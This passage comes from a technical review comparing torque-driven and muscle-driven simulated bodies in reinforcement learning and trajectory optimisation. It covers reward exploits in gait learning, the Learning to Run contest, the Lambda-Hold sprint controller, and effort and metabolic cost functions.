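$$r = \exp\left(\max\{0,\ \min(10,\ 100v)\}\right) - 1,$$

where $v$ is the upward speed of its centre of mass. It also received a bonus of 1 for not having fallen, minus small penalties. If $v$ is in metres per second, the reward reaches its ceiling of about 22,000 per step at an upward speed of only 0.1. A single step at that speed earns more than 20 times the survival bonus for a full episode of 1,000 steps, so a fall costs the biped little except the chance to hop again.

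The torque-driven policies tended to jump very high once, then tip past the permitted trunk angle, which ended the episode. In the experiment that varied actuator strength, none of them learned to hop repeatedly. The muscle-driven policies jumped lower but kept hopping. Even so, a few torque-driven runs scored higher than every muscle-driven run.

*FreeMusco* (2025) made a similar comparison for walking. It trained a torque-driven and a muscle-driven humanoid with the same loss formulation and no recorded motion. The torque-driven humanoid couldn't keep its balance until the researchers tuned its torque range, and then it walked with short, rapid, unnatural steps. The muscle-driven humanoid walked naturally. This result favours muscles, but the torque-driven humanoid's sensitivity to its torque range suggests that better torque limits might provide some of the same benefit.

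### Muscle limits without muscles

*Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation* tested that possibility by keeping the joint motors and giving them limits learned from a muscle model. In a given posture and at given joint speeds, the model's muscles can produce only certain combinations of joint torques. If $D(a,q,\dot q)$ is the torque vector that activations $a$ produce, the smallest correction to a command $\tau$ is

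$$R(q,\dot q,\tau) = \arg\min_{\Delta\tau}\lVert\Delta\tau\rVert \quad\text{such that}\quad \tau-\Delta\tau = D(a,q,\dot q)\ \text{for some}\ 0\le a\le 1.$$

In reinforcement learning, the body receives the torque $\tau-R$, which equals $\tau$ when $\tau$ is within the limits and is otherwise the nearest possible torque. Solving for $R$ at every step would be slow, so the researchers solved for it in a million random cases in advance and trained a neural network to predict it.

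A second network estimated the effort behind a feasible torque, as the smallest strength-weighted sum of activations that could produce it:

$$E(q,\dot q,\tau) = \min_{0\le a\le 1}\sum_j F_{0,j}\,a_j \quad\text{such that}\quad \tau = D(a,q,\dot q).$$

The paper proves that trajectory optimisation with these two functions has the same minimum objective value as optimisation with the muscles themselves. The proof assumes rigid tendons, no delay between excitation and activation, and muscles that always share the work in the way that takes the least effort, which excludes co-contraction. The trained networks only approximate the two functions, with reported test accuracies of 95% for the limits and 92% for the effort.

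In one test, an optimiser made a planar body jump as high as possible from a crouch. The body reached 1.6 metres with constant torque limits of 200 N m at the hip, knee and ankle, 1.26 metres with the learned limits, and 1.27 metres with muscles. With constant limits, it bent its knee and ankle much further than a person would, which gave it a longer distance to push through. In one of these postures it used 163 N m at a joint where the nearest feasible solution had 102 N m. The 200 N m limit is within human strength, but only in a better posture.

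Swinging from a bar gave the same pattern. The body with constant limits left the bar at a forward speed of 3.7 metres per second, compared with 2.9 for both the body with muscles and the body with learned limits. The researchers deliberately did not tune the constant limits, and they say that trial and error could find better ones for a given task.

In both tasks, the learned limits removed the exploit as well as muscles did. But built-in feedback does little for an optimiser that plans the whole movement in advance, with no disturbances, and might be more useful to a policy that learns by trial and error.

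The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 3D humanoid to walk and run, with a reward for speed, balance and low effort. Learned torque limits worked better than muscles in these tests. To speed up muscle-driven training, they replaced the muscle calculations with another neural network, which cut the time for 300 iterations from 36 hours to 2.5. With constant torque limits, the humanoid moved its ankles too fast and twisted its body from side to side as it walked. The learned limits kept its torques feasible, and adding the learned effort function made its steps slower and longer and reduced the twisting.

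At higher target speeds, the humanoid with constant limits always learned a rapid hop, whereas the one with learned limits ran. The runner's hip and ankle torques resembled human ones, but it lacked the large knee-straightening torque that people use early in stance. The muscle-driven humanoid didn't learn to run at any effort weight the researchers tried, and it learned to walk only when the effort term penalised joint torques instead of muscle activation. They suggest that choosing torques makes the search easier, because the policy doesn't have to find a good activation pattern among the many that give the same torque.

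### Separating limits, feedback and the number of commands

The table shows how far each comparison isolates the three changes that come with muscles.

| Comparison | Torque limits | Built-in feedback | Number of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torques and muscles | Differ | Differs | Higher with muscles |
| Constant and learned torque limits | Differ | Differs only at the limits | Same |
| Learned torque limits and muscles | Nearly the same | Differs | Higher with muscles |
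| Torques and target angles | Same | Differs | Same |
| Muscles with and without the force-velocity curve | Differ | Differs | Same |

The comparison between torques and target angles best isolates the effect of feedback. Peng and van de Panne used the same torque limits for both, and the biped needed six commands either way, so feedback is the likely reason that target angles tracked the reference walk better. *Learning to Locomote* found that target angles often sped up early learning from scratch but helped far more with imitation, where the reference pose already provides a good target. In precise reaching, Wochner and colleagues found that target angles did worse than plain torques, so a spring and damper can't fully explain the advantage of muscles in that task.

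The activation delay cannot explain why the arm learned better with muscles. When Wochner and colleagues applied the same kind of delay to torque commands as to muscle commands, the arm still learned less well with torques. Doubling the torque limit from 30 to 60 N m generally made the torque-driven arm learn less well but resist disturbances better. The muscle-driven arm used at most about 30 N m in normal reaching and could reach 60 N m when a disturbance moved it, without waiting for a new command. This let it learn with low torques and still resist strong disturbances.

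When individual muscle properties were switched off in smooth reaching, removing the force-velocity curve did the most harm and made the results worse than with plain torques. Removing the activation delay had a smaller effect. The force-velocity curve both limits fast movement and damps it, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. Damping seems the more likely explanation because the task rewards the arm for stopping smoothly.

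Two recent studies found benefits from springs or passive joints without a full muscle model. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), a simulated rat earned the highest reward when its controller set pairs of opposed springs, and the lowest when it set torques. The controller imitates animal neural circuits, and this design may suit springs better than torques. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploits Passive Body Dynamics for High-Performance Biped Robot Locomotion* (2026) compared a torque-driven biped with one whose passive joints gave way more easily under load. The second biped fell more at first and learned more slowly, but its movements settled into a consistent pattern, unlike those of the torque-driven biped.

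The effect of the number of commands is the least clear. The muscle-driven arm learned faster than the torque-driven one despite having at least twice as many commands, so a modest increase doesn't prevent learning, but the humanoid that failed to run had 86 muscle units in its legs. None of these experiments changed the number of muscles while keeping the body's strength and mechanics the same.

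### Exploits that appear under torques but not under muscles

The high jump is the clearest case in which the same body, objective and optimiser produce an exploit with torques but not with muscles. The torque-driven jump exceeds what muscles can do, and the learned limits show that making strength depend on posture is enough to prevent it. But the jump comes from trajectory optimisation and isn't a gait. None of the comparisons above establishes the same result for a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning, although several come close.

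*Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation* provides the closest comparison. Its humanoid with constant torque limits moved its ankles too fast, and it hopped at low effort weights. The muscle-driven version, trained with the same learning method and the same kind of effort penalty, walked at every effort weight that allowed it to learn. Learned torque limits also prevented the overly fast ankle motion, so muscles weren't necessary for that.

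But they did not prevent hopping, and apart from approximation errors they allow only torques that the muscles could produce. So the muscles must have been strong enough to hop, but the policy didn't learn to hop or run. A better learning algorithm might find both movements, so the absence of hopping is weak evidence that muscles rule it out.

The single jumps in *Learning with Muscles* have a similar problem. Falling lost the biped little reward, but a biped that could jump that high and land would have earned even more by jumping again. Wochner and colleagues attribute the falls to unstable exploration, which makes the behaviour look more like a failure to learn than an exploit. *FreeMusco* shows an unnatural torque-driven walk, but not whether its short steps needed impossible torques or exploited a gap in the objective.

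In Peng and van de Panne's experiments, a simulated dog coped surprisingly well with bumpy ground under a torque policy, but much worse under a muscle policy. The torque policy also made the dog jitter unnaturally, which may explain the result. An episode ended only if the dog's trunk stayed on the ground for some time, and the researchers suspected that the jitter kept breaking this contact, so the simulator never registered a fall.

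## What muscle-driven agents learn when only the task is rewarded

Several groups have rewarded muscle-driven bodies for speed or distance, with little or no penalty for effort, and strange gaits appeared. These rewards were close to task-only, so the results suggest that muscles alone are not enough to prevent such gaits.

Such a gait may earn the most reward available, or the search may have stalled before finding a better one, as Irpan suspected of his upside-down cheetah. Comparing scores can often distinguish the two, because if any other gait earns more in the same body under the same reward, the strange gait isn't the optimum.

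### The Learning to Run contest

The 2017 contest that Kidziński and colleagues organised drew 442 teams. An entry scored the distance in metres that the skeleton's pelvis travelled in ten seconds, and a run ended early if the pelvis dropped below 0.65 metres. Soft balls on the ground served as obstacles, and the organisers could also weaken the psoas, a muscle that swings the leg forward. The skeleton paid nothing for muscle effort. It paid only for straining its ligaments, which the model represents as springs that resist the hip, knee and ankle near the ends of their range:

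$$\text{score} = X(T) - \lambda\int_0^T \sqrt{L(t)}\;dt$$

Here $X(T)$ is the final position of the pelvis and $L(t)$ is the sum of the squared ligament forces. The organisers write that they mistakenly set $\lambda$ far too low, at $10^{-7}$, so a skeleton whose ligaments pulled with 1,000 N for the full ten seconds would lose one millimetre from its score. The contest page, AIcrowd's *nips 2017 learning to run*, gave entrants a different penalty, the total ligament force divided by 1,000, which is ten thousand times larger. Entrants may have believed that ligament forces affected their scores, but in practice the score measured distance.

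Stelmaszczyk, who entered with Piotr Jarosik and came 22nd with 18.62 metres, reports that they trained their skeleton on speed instead of distance, and that many runs got stuck jumping in place. A small bonus for every time step survived got it to take a first step. The head wobbled back and forth, so they added a reward for keeping it ahead of the pelvis, which made the skeleton lean forward. Both legs stayed straight, or at best only one did. They added a penalty for straight legs so close to the deadline that they could only say it "probably helps".

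Other teams had similar trouble. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) collects reports from eight of them, which describe kangaroo-like jumping, legs that never bent, policies that relied on one leg, and muscle commands stuck at 0 or 1. The stuck commands are unsurprising, since the reward penalized full excitation no more than rest. Some skeletons stood still to collect a survival bonus that the entrants themselves had added. The teams' remedies included a reward for bending the knees, training on mirrored experience so that both legs learned the same skills, and frame skipping, which repeats each command for several steps.

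The model's muscles can produce all these gaits, but people don't run this way. The gaits probably didn't depend on simulator errors, at least in Stelmaszczyk's case. He and Jarosik trained with the simulator's accuracy loosened from 0.1% to 3%, which made it about three times faster, while the contest server kept the stricter setting. A gait that relied on the extra numerical error would have done worse on the server, but they noticed no significant difference in scores.

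Most of the odd gaits look like the results of stalled searches. A skeleton jumping in place covers almost no ground, while the best score in the contest was 45.97 metres, an average of 4.6 metres per second from a standing start. Hopping is less obviously a failure. Henryk Michalewski's policy, which controlled all 18 muscles separately, settled on a fast hop that Stelmaszczyk calls a "quite good local maximum". Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik deliberately tried to make an agent hop by sending the right leg's nine commands to the left leg too, but it coped badly with obstacles.

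The fastest entries ran, but not quite like people. Kidziński and colleagues tested the submitted controllers on flat ground and compared their joint angles with those of 20 people running at 4 metres per second. As in human running, the legs extended to push off and flexed to swing forward. But the hips moved through too large a range, and the knees were too bent when the foot landed. The knees also bent most at about 80% of the gait cycle, rather than 65% as in the human runners.

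The organisers suggest that the flat body is part of the cause, because it can't swing a leg outward to clear the ground and has to lift it higher. They also suggest adding an energy term to the reward. They think it likely that nobody had found the best solution, so the contest can't show whether that solution would still have the remaining differences. Muscles and a distance reward did not reliably lead to a normal run, even though many teams added terms of their own during training.

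### Crossed legs at top speed

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues also trained their four models to run as fast as possible, as reported in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023), the preprint of their 2025 walking study. They rewarded the speed of the body's centre of mass, dropped the effort cost, and removed the 0.5 cap on muscle excitations. They kept two pain penalties, one on the torque from a joint pushed past its limit and one on foot forces above 1.2 times body weight. People running at speed produce forces well above that threshold, so the force penalty discourages hard landings even in an ordinary run.

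The agents' legs often crossed and collided, so they hopped instead of running. The researchers then added a penalty on collision forces between body parts. With this penalty, the four models reached the following top speeds, each the best of 20 runs.

| Model | Muscles | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| H0918 | 18 | 5.38 m/s |
| H1622 | 22 | 5.04 m/s |
| H2190 | 90 | 6.49 m/s |
| MyoLeg | 80 | 5.44 m/s |

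The three Hyfydy models mostly matched human runners in hip movement and ground reaction force, but all the models matched human data less closely in running than in walking. MyoLeg's trunk swung strongly from side to side. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that adding arms or rewarding a steady head might reduce such faults.

Crossed-leg hopping breaks no law of physics, and the model's muscles were evidently strong enough for it. A person could try it too, but would get some bruises. The agents could use contact between the legs because the reward penalized pain in the joints and under the feet but not pain from the legs hitting each other. The researchers don't report how fast the agents hopped before this contact was penalized. The hop was a true exploit if the hoppers were faster than the runners that replaced them, but if they were slower, the penalty steered the search away from a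 poor local optimum.

### Lambda-Hold's task and reflex law

Lee and colleagues went further in stripping down the reward, and compared several ways of searching under it. They trained H2190 to sprint with the reward

$$r = \exp(v_x)\cdot\exp\left(-\left(\frac{v_z}{0.1}\right)^2\right),$$

where $v_x$ is the forward speed of the centre of mass and $v_z$ its sideways speed, both in metres per second. An episode ended when the centre of mass fell below 0.5 metres or the head below 0.9. The reward had no term for effort, posture, joint limits or symmetry.

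The reward per step is 1 for standing still, about 13 for running straight ahead at 2.6 metres per second, and about 110 at 4.7. It grows exponentially with speed, so each extra bit of speed adds more reward than the last. Lee and colleagues describe the reward as forward speed alone, but it also depends heavily on sideways speed. Drifting sideways at 0.1 metres per second cuts the reward by 63%, and drifting at 0.2 cuts it by 98%. This penalty may well have prevented some of the swaying that MyoLeg showed.

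Their controller, Lambda-Hold, changes what the policy commands. Instead of an excitation, the policy gives each muscle a threshold length $\lambda_i$, and a fixed rule modelled on the stretch reflex turns it into an excitation:

$$u_i = \left[\,50\,(\ell_i - \lambda_i) + 0.1\,\max(0, v_i)\,\right]_0^1$$

The muscle's length $\ell_i$ and lengthening speed $v_i$ are in units of its optimal fibre length, and the brackets keep the result between 0 and 1. The policy can set thresholds between 0.6 and 1.2.

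A muscle at its optimal length, 1.00, with a threshold of 0.99 has an excitation of 0.5. It switches off if it shortens by 1% and is fully on if it lengthens by 1%. Stretching at two lengths per second would add 0.2 to the excitation. To bend a joint, the policy can lower the flexors' thresholds, so that they pull until they shorten to the new length, and raise the extensors' thresholds, so that they stay off unless they are stretched past the new length. This scheme is much like the target-angle controllers that Peng and van de Panne tested, in which a spring and damper at the joint produced the torque.

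The idea comes from the equilibrium-point hypothesis, Anatol Feldman's theory that the brain controls movement by setting muscle thresholds. Critics object that fast movements would need implausibly elaborate sequences of thresholds. Lee and colleagues reply that their sprinter needs only eight updates per gait cycle, though they offer the controller as a demonstration, not a claim about how the nervous system works.

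The policy chooses new thresholds each time a foot lands or leaves the ground, and usually once in between. It then holds them while the reflex rule adjusts the excitations every 10 milliseconds. When the researchers tried fixed intervals, the stride period tended to settle at multiples of the interval, which stopped the policy from finding a faster rhythm. Tying decisions to foot contact solves this, but it also builds some knowledge of gait into the controller, so the policy gets a good deal of help even though the reward is minimal.

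### One reward, five controllers

Lee and colleagues trained five controllers on the same body and task, with five random seeds each. Four used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), and the fifth, DEP-RL, used its own learning algorithm.

| Controller | What the policy sets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 90 excitations every 10 ms | A step or two, then a dive |
| Synergy | 30 values every 10 ms, which fixed patterns expand into excitations | A step or two, then a dive |
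| Excitation-hold | 90 excitations, held between gait events | About ten times the reward of plain SAC |
| DEP-RL | 90 excitations every 10 ms, with a separate exploration rule during training | About 2.6 m/s, leaning and asymmetric |
| Lambda-Hold | 90 threshold lengths, held between gait events | About 4.7 m/s, a coordinated sprint |

The diving agents kicked the standing foot hard backward, pitched the trunk forward and dived to the ground, and their training then stopped improving. Falling forward gains speed quickly, and the exponential reward is high for a short burst of speed. Staying upright and accelerating earns a far higher reward, but training has to reach that behavior by chance.

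Such a chance is remote with ninety separate muscles. Reinforcement learning explores by adding random changes to the commands, and changes to different muscles tend to cancel at the joint. If eight equally strong muscles cross a joint and each gets an independent random change, the typical effect on torque is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times that of one change. If all eight changes turn the joint the same way, the effect is eight times that of one. In Lambda-Hold, muscles that do the same job change length together, so the reflex rule tends to recruit them together.

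Holding the commands also helps, because activation dynamics smooth out a change that lasts 10 milliseconds, while one that lasts a tenth of a second moves a limb. The contest entrants who used frame skipping exploited the same effect. Excitation-hold, which isolates the effect of holding, still earned less than a tenth of Lambda-Hold's reward, so most of the gain came from the thresholds and the reflex.

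To check that the controllers differed in exploration, Lee and colleagues counted the combinations of joint speeds that each visited. Lambda-Hold reached about two and a half times as many as DEP-RL and seven times as many as plain SAC. This gap could partly result from success, since a sprinter moves its joints in ways that a body on the ground can't. But the variety of joint speeds in equal-sized samples, another measure, was already greatest for Lambda-Hold at the first evaluation.

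The synergy controller's failure is surprising because its muscle patterns were extracted from Lambda-Hold's best sprints. It had suitable combinations of muscles and still dived. But the researchers had left out the left-right mirroring that the method's inventors used in training.

DEP-RL can do better than the leaning, lopsided gait it had found by the end of this training budget. It was still improving when training ended, and Lee and colleagues had changed its default settings only to suit their shorter time step. A runner that Schumacher and colleagues trained with DEP-RL reached 6.49 metres per second on the same skeleton. But they used a different reward and had matched the muscle forces of the Hyfydy and MuJoCo models, which probably made H2190 stronger.

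### How closely the sprint resembles a person's

Lambda-Hold's runner alternated its legs evenly, although nothing in the reward or controller required symmetry. Lee and colleagues compared the runner with people on a treadmill at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 metres per second. Its ground reaction force had a single peak, as in human running, and was about as large as theirs at each speed.

The model's joint-angle curves had the right shape, but their range was too small as it sped up. At 2.5 metres per second, its knee bent to 85 degrees in swing, close to the human 93. People's knees bend further at higher speeds, to 108 and then 117 degrees, but the model's didn't. The comparison is rougher at the lower speeds, because the model was accelerating through them while the people ran at a steady pace.

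Muscle activity matched less well. The researchers compared 11 muscles with EMG from 19 people running at 5 metres per second and found a mean correlation of 0.42 between the average curves.

| Muscle | Correlation with EMG |
|---|---|
| Calf (soleus and both heads of gastrocnemius) | 0.80 to 0.87 |
| Hamstrings (biceps femoris, semitendinosus) | 0.62, 0.52 |
| Gluteus maximus | 0.50 |
| Rectus femoris (front of the thigh) | 0.49 |
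| Vastus lateralis and medialis (front of the thigh) | 0.27, 0.00 |
| Gluteus medius (side of the hip) | 0.19 |
| Tibialis anterior (shin) | −0.44 |

The activity of the model's calf muscles, which drive the push-off, matches that of human runners well. Most of the disagreement is in swing, when the model kept the gluteus medius and both vasti active although human runners nearly rest them. The task reward does little to discourage muscle activity that doesn't slow the runner down. The correlations also can't detect excessive effort, because Lee and colleagues scaled each curve to its own peak. A simulated muscle at full activation could correlate perfectly with a human muscle at a third of that level.

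The muscles did restrain the runner's sprinting speed. The reward had no upper limit, but the force-velocity limit on the hip flexors kept the runner near 4.7 metres per second. When Lee and colleagues gradually doubled the maximum shortening speed of every muscle, the top speed rose 38%, to about 6.5 metres per second.

That run also restarted some episodes from the policy's best sprints. They had added these restarts because the policy kept losing its ability to sprint while it relearned how to accelerate. Restarts alone steadied the training but left the top speed near 4.7. They treat the top speed of 6.5 as a diagnostic rather than a performance result because they didn't fit the doubled muscle shortening speed to measurements of any group of people.

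### What the sprint implies about odd gaits

Lambda-Hold gives direct evidence that a stalled search can produce an odd gait. Plain SAC dived and Lambda-Hold sprinted with the same body, reward, stopping rule and learning algorithm. The sprint earned roughly a hundred times as much or more, so the dive can't be the optimum. DEP-RL's leaning gait can't be either, since at its speed each step earns about an eighth of what the sprint earns. In both cases the search needed repair, and adding reward terms for posture might have hidden the fault.

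The sprint also suggests that the muscle-driven humanoid in *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation* failed to run because of a poor search, not because of its muscles. Muscle-driven policies may therefore sometimes look well behaved only because the search was too poor to find exploits.

Lambda-Hold provides less evidence about whether the best-performing gait might be a strange one. It found a human-like sprint that outperforms several strange gaits, but nobody has ruled out a stranger gait that outperforms the sprint. The reflex rule and the timing of decisions favour some movements over others, and a controller without them might find a faster gait that looks worse. This possibility is not far-fetched, because Schumacher and colleagues' crossed-leg hoppers had the same skeleton and a reward that also centred on speed.

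The study also does not isolate what the muscles contributed. Lee and colleagues did not train a torque-driven body with the same reward, and their reflex rule needs muscle lengths to work. The higher top speed with faster muscles shows that muscle properties limited sprinting speed, but not that they made the sprint human-like.

Sprinting is also an unusually favourable task. Lee and colleagues chose it because its goal is uncontroversial, whereas any reward for walking contains a debatable assumption about what people optimise. A sprinter needs nearly all of its muscles' strength, so it can waste little in the movements that matter most for speed. Walking uses only a small part of that strength, and many gaits can reach a modest speed. In Schumacher and colleagues' walking task, every gait at or above 1.2 metres per second earns the full reward for speed, whether the walker strides, shuffles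 or hops. Even a perfect search would not favour striding unless another part of the objective penalised the other gaits more heavily.

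## Effort and metabolic cost functions and the gaits they select

Many gaits can reach a modest speed, and biomechanists usually choose among them by penalising effort. Denayer and colleagues reviewed 114 papers on predictive simulation and found an effort or energy term in 73% of those that used optimisation. The most common term, used in 43%, penalises muscle activation. An overlapping 40% penalise metabolic cost, an estimate of the chemical energy that the muscles use.

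Much of the evidence on which gaits these costs select comes from trajectory optimisation, which finds a whole movement at once by minimising a cost function under physical constraints. Speed is normally one of the constraints, so the optimiser can't trade effort against speed as a reinforcement-learning policy can. The cost function then determines most of the features of the gait that the body and the task don't fix. Other researchers optimise the settings of a reflex-based controller, which computes each excitation from signals such as muscle length, muscle force and the tilt of the trunk.

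### Charging for activation

The simplest effort cost raises each muscle's activation $a_i$ to a power $p$, adds up the muscles, and divides the total over the movement by the distance travelled, $d$:

$$J_p = \frac{1}{d}\int_0^T \sum_i a_i(t)^p\,dt$$

Squares and cubes are common, and Denayer and colleagues found exponents as high as 10. The exponent determines how muscles share a load. Suppose two muscles pull the same way on a still joint with equal moment arms. The weak one can produce 1 unit of force and the strong one 2, and together they must supply 1.5, so $a_w + 2a_s = 1.5$. With $p=1$ the strong muscle does all the work, because it gives twice as much force for the same activation. With a higher exponent, the cost is lowest when a little more force would cost the same from either muscle, which happens when

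$$\frac{a_s}{a_w} = 2^{1/(p-1)}.$$

| Exponent | Weak muscle | Strong muscle |
|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 0 | 0.75 |
| $p=2$ | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| $p=3$ | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| $p=10$ | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Very large $p$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The exponent also affects how a muscle spreads its activity over time. Under $p=1$, a muscle that is fully active for a tenth of the stride adds as much to the cost as one that stays at 0.1 throughout. Under $p=3$, the burst adds 100 times as much. Because muscles tire faster when they work near their maximum, researchers often describe minimising a cost with a high exponent as minimising fatigue. Johnson, Bianco and Finley (2022), in *Patterns of asymmetry and energy cost generated from predictive simulations of hemiparetic gait*, use $p=3$ with excitations in place of activations.

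These sums charge a small muscle as much as a large one for the same activation. A second version weights each muscle by its volume $V_i$:

$$J_{V,p} = \frac{1}{d}\int_0^T \sum_i V_i\,a_i(t)^p\,dt$$

Miller and Russell Esposito (2021), in *Transtibial limb loss does not increase metabolic cost in three-dimensional computer simulations*, use a similar function, which weights squared excitations by muscle mass, as a substitute for metabolic cost. If the two example muscles have fibres of equal length, the strong one has twice the volume, and any exponent above 1 gives both muscles an activation of 0.5. With $p=1$, every way of sharing the load gives the same cost.

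Volume weighting also removes an artefact of how modellers divide the anatomy. Suppose a modeller represents the strong muscle as two bundles with a strength of 1 each. Under the plain squared cost, all three actuators then have an activation of 0.5, so the weak muscle's activation rises from 0.3 to 0.5 although the body hasn't changed. The volume-weighted cost gives 0.5 before and after the split. This matters when comparing models that divide the same muscles differently, such as H2190 and MyoFullBody.

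### Charging for energy

A metabolic model estimates the power that each muscle consumes from its activation, force, fibre length and fibre speed. Bhargava, Pandy and Anderson's model of 2004 adds up four parts:

$$\dot E = \dot A + \dot M + \dot S + \dot W$$

Activation heat $\dot A$ comes mainly from moving calcium inside the fibre, and maintenance heat $\dot M$ from keeping up force. Shortening heat $\dot S$ is the extra heat of a muscle that changes length, and $\dot W$ is mechanical work, the fibre's force multiplied by its shortening speed. Umberger, Gerritsen and Martin's model of 2003 has the same ingredients, but combines the first two and gives each rate per kilogram of muscle:

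$$\dot E = m\left(\dot h_{AM} + \dot h_{SL} + \dot w\right)$$

Here $m$ is the muscle's mass, $\dot h_{AM}$ is activation and maintenance heat, $\dot h_{SL}$ is the heat of shortening or lengthening, and $\dot w$ is work. The coefficients in such models come from experiments on small bundles of isolated animal fibres, according to *Benchmarking the predictive capability of human gait simulations* (Afschrift, Kistemaker and colleagues, 2025).

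The joint in the example is still, so its muscles do no work and produce no shortening heat. The remaining energy use rises roughly in proportion to active muscle mass, so energy behaves much like the volume-weighted cost with $p=1$. Minimising energy then does little to determine which muscle carries the load, even when it clearly favours one movement over another.

To compare whole gaits, researchers usually divide the energy by body mass $M$ and distance to get the cost of transport:

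$$\text{COT} = \frac{1}{M d}\int_0^T \sum_i \dot E_i\,dt$$

Some versions add the energy the body uses at rest. Dividing by distance matters when the walker can choose its speed, because a walker that minimised energy per second would stand still. For example, if the total power is $2 + 1.3v^2$ watts per kilogram at a speed of $v$ metres per second, energy per metre is lowest at about 1.24 metres per second, where it is 3.2 joules per kilogram. It rises to 4.1 at 0.6 metres per second, because the walker takes longer to cover each metre and so uses more resting energy, and to 3.6 at 2 metres per second.

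### Straight knees in flat models

In *Optimality principles for prediction of human gait* (2010), Ackermann and van den Bogert compared a family of these costs by trajectory optimisation on a two-dimensional body with 16 muscles. The fatigue-like costs, which had exponents of 2 or more and no volume weighting, produced a realistic gait in which the knee bent during stance. The energy-like costs, which had exponents of up to 3 and volume weighting, produced one with a nearly straight stance leg. They concluded that people may walk in a way that limits fatigue.

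The formulas suggest why a volume-weighted cost with a low exponent favors straight legs. A person standing on a bent knee needs the vasti at the front of the thigh, whereas a straight leg carries much of the load through bone. If the vasti work at an activation of 0.2, a cubed cost adds only 0.008 for each of them. The volume-weighted cost adds far more, so straightening the knee reduces it a lot. People can walk on straight legs, but they don't normally do it.

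Denayer and colleagues note that the straight-leg gaits also had higher impact forces. *Optimal Control Based Stiffness Identification of an Ankle-Foot Orthosis Using a Predictive Walking Model* states that the peak ground reaction forces in Ackermann and van den Bogert's results were twice those of healthy walking. A bent knee therefore doesn't show that the rest of the gait is realistic.

High impacts also appear in much simpler models. In *The Cost of Leg Forces in Bipedal Locomotion* (Rebula and Kuo, 2015), minimising the mechanical work of the legs produces both walking and running. The ground forces have two peaks in walking and one in running, as in real gaits, but the peaks are too high and abrupt. Penalising how quickly the force changes fixed this, provided that the cost function still included work, but penalising the size of the force did not. With both work and the rate of force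 change in the cost function, the walking forces closely matched human ones ($R^2=0.96$, where 1 is a perfect match).

### Trunk sway in three dimensions

*Optimizing Locomotion Controllers Using Biologically-Based Actuators and Objectives* (Wang, Hamner and colleagues, 2012) brought metabolic cost into computer animation. Eight Hill-type muscles in each leg of a 3D humanoid drove the forward and backward movement of the hip, knee and ankle. An optimiser tuned the controller to minimise metabolic energy while meeting several task terms, such as those for locomotion. Wang and colleagues report that the biological actuators and objectives made the gaits measurably more realistic, and that the same energy measure worked for walking and running. Because the objective also contained the task terms, the result doesn't show that minimising energy alone would produce these gaits.

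Falisse, Serrancolí and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models*, tested the parts of a mixed cost separately. Their body had 29 degrees of freedom, 92 muscles for the legs and trunk, and motors in the arms. The optimiser had to find a symmetrical gait at 1.33 metres per second, the preferred speed of the one adult they had recorded, that minimised

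$$J=\frac{1}{d}\int_0^{t_f}\left(w_1\lVert\dot E\rVert^2+w_2\lVert a\rVert^2+w_3\lVert\ddot q\rVert^2+w_4\lVert T_p\rVert^2+w_5\lVert e_{\text{arms}}\rVert^2\right)dt.$$

The cost function penalizes metabolic power, activation, joint acceleration, passive joint torque and the commands to the arm motors. The researchers calculated metabolic power with Bhargava's model and adjusted the weights of the terms by hand until the walk looked human. These weights gave a cost of transport of 3.55 joules per kilogram per metre, within the measured range of 3.35 ± 0.25. The researchers then changed one term at a time.

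| Change to the cost | Effect on the walk |
|---|---|
| None | Human-like, but the knee is too straight in mid-stance and the ankle extends too little at push-off |
| Metabolic power no longer squared | Knee bends more, but the trunk sways too much and steps are wider |
| Metabolic power removed | Also more knee bend, trunk sway and step width |
| Activation removed | Several muscles are unrealistically active |
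| Passive torque removed | Knee overextends |

Joint acceleration has less to do with effort, but the optimiser needed this term to converge reliably and to produce smooth movement.

The results for the walker with no metabolic term qualify Ackermann and van den Bogert's conclusion. In three dimensions, a cost based mainly on activation still produced a bent knee, but the walker also swayed from side to side. A two-dimensional model can't sway sideways, so testing the cost on one can't reveal this fault.

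Minimising the sum of each muscle's squared metabolic power is also quite different from minimising the total energy a person burns. Two muscles using 10 watts each use the same total power as one using 20 watts, but their squared cost is 200 rather than 400. In the load-sharing example, if power is proportional to active volume, the squared cost is lowest when both muscles use the same power, with the weak muscle working at 0.75 and the strong one at 0.375. A squared energy term by itself can therefore overwork small muscles, which may be why removing the activation term caused unrealistically high activations.

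The choice of metabolic model affected the gait less than the form of the cost function did. Falisse and colleagues replaced Bhargava's model with two versions of Umberger's and one by Uchida and colleagues. All four models produced broadly similar walking, with some differences at the hip, knee and ankle that Falisse and colleagues attributed to the heat the models assign to lengthening muscles.

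Trajectory optimisation can also stall at a poor solution. When Falisse and colleagues started the search from recorded running, they got a different gait with a much higher cost. Starting from recorded walking or from a nearly random starting point led to the normal gait. As with the diving sprinters, comparing scores reveals a stalled search. The swaying walks are more likely to be caused by the cost function, because the researchers ran each search from two starting points and kept the lower-cost result.

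### Combining several criteria

Veerkamp, Waterval and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating cost function criteria in predicting healthy gait*, tested how well each criterion predicts gait without the others. They used a planar model with 18 muscles and a reflex-based controller. The optimiser adjusted 98 parameters, most of them reflex settings, over ten-second simulations, and they kept the best of six runs for each cost function. The model could move at any speed above 0.5 metres per second. Every run also penalised falling and extreme ankle angles, so no criterion was tested entirely alone.

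One study separately minimised cost of transport, squared activation, head acceleration and the rate of change of the ground force. It then combined these in steps, testing five weights for each new term, and added a penalty for resting on the knee's end stop. It compared the results with averages from healthy adults.

| Cost | Mean $R^2$ | Mean error, in standard deviations of the human data |
|---|---|---|
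| Single criteria | 0.37 to 0.56 | 3.47 to 4.63 |
| Weighted combination | 0.72 | 2.10 |

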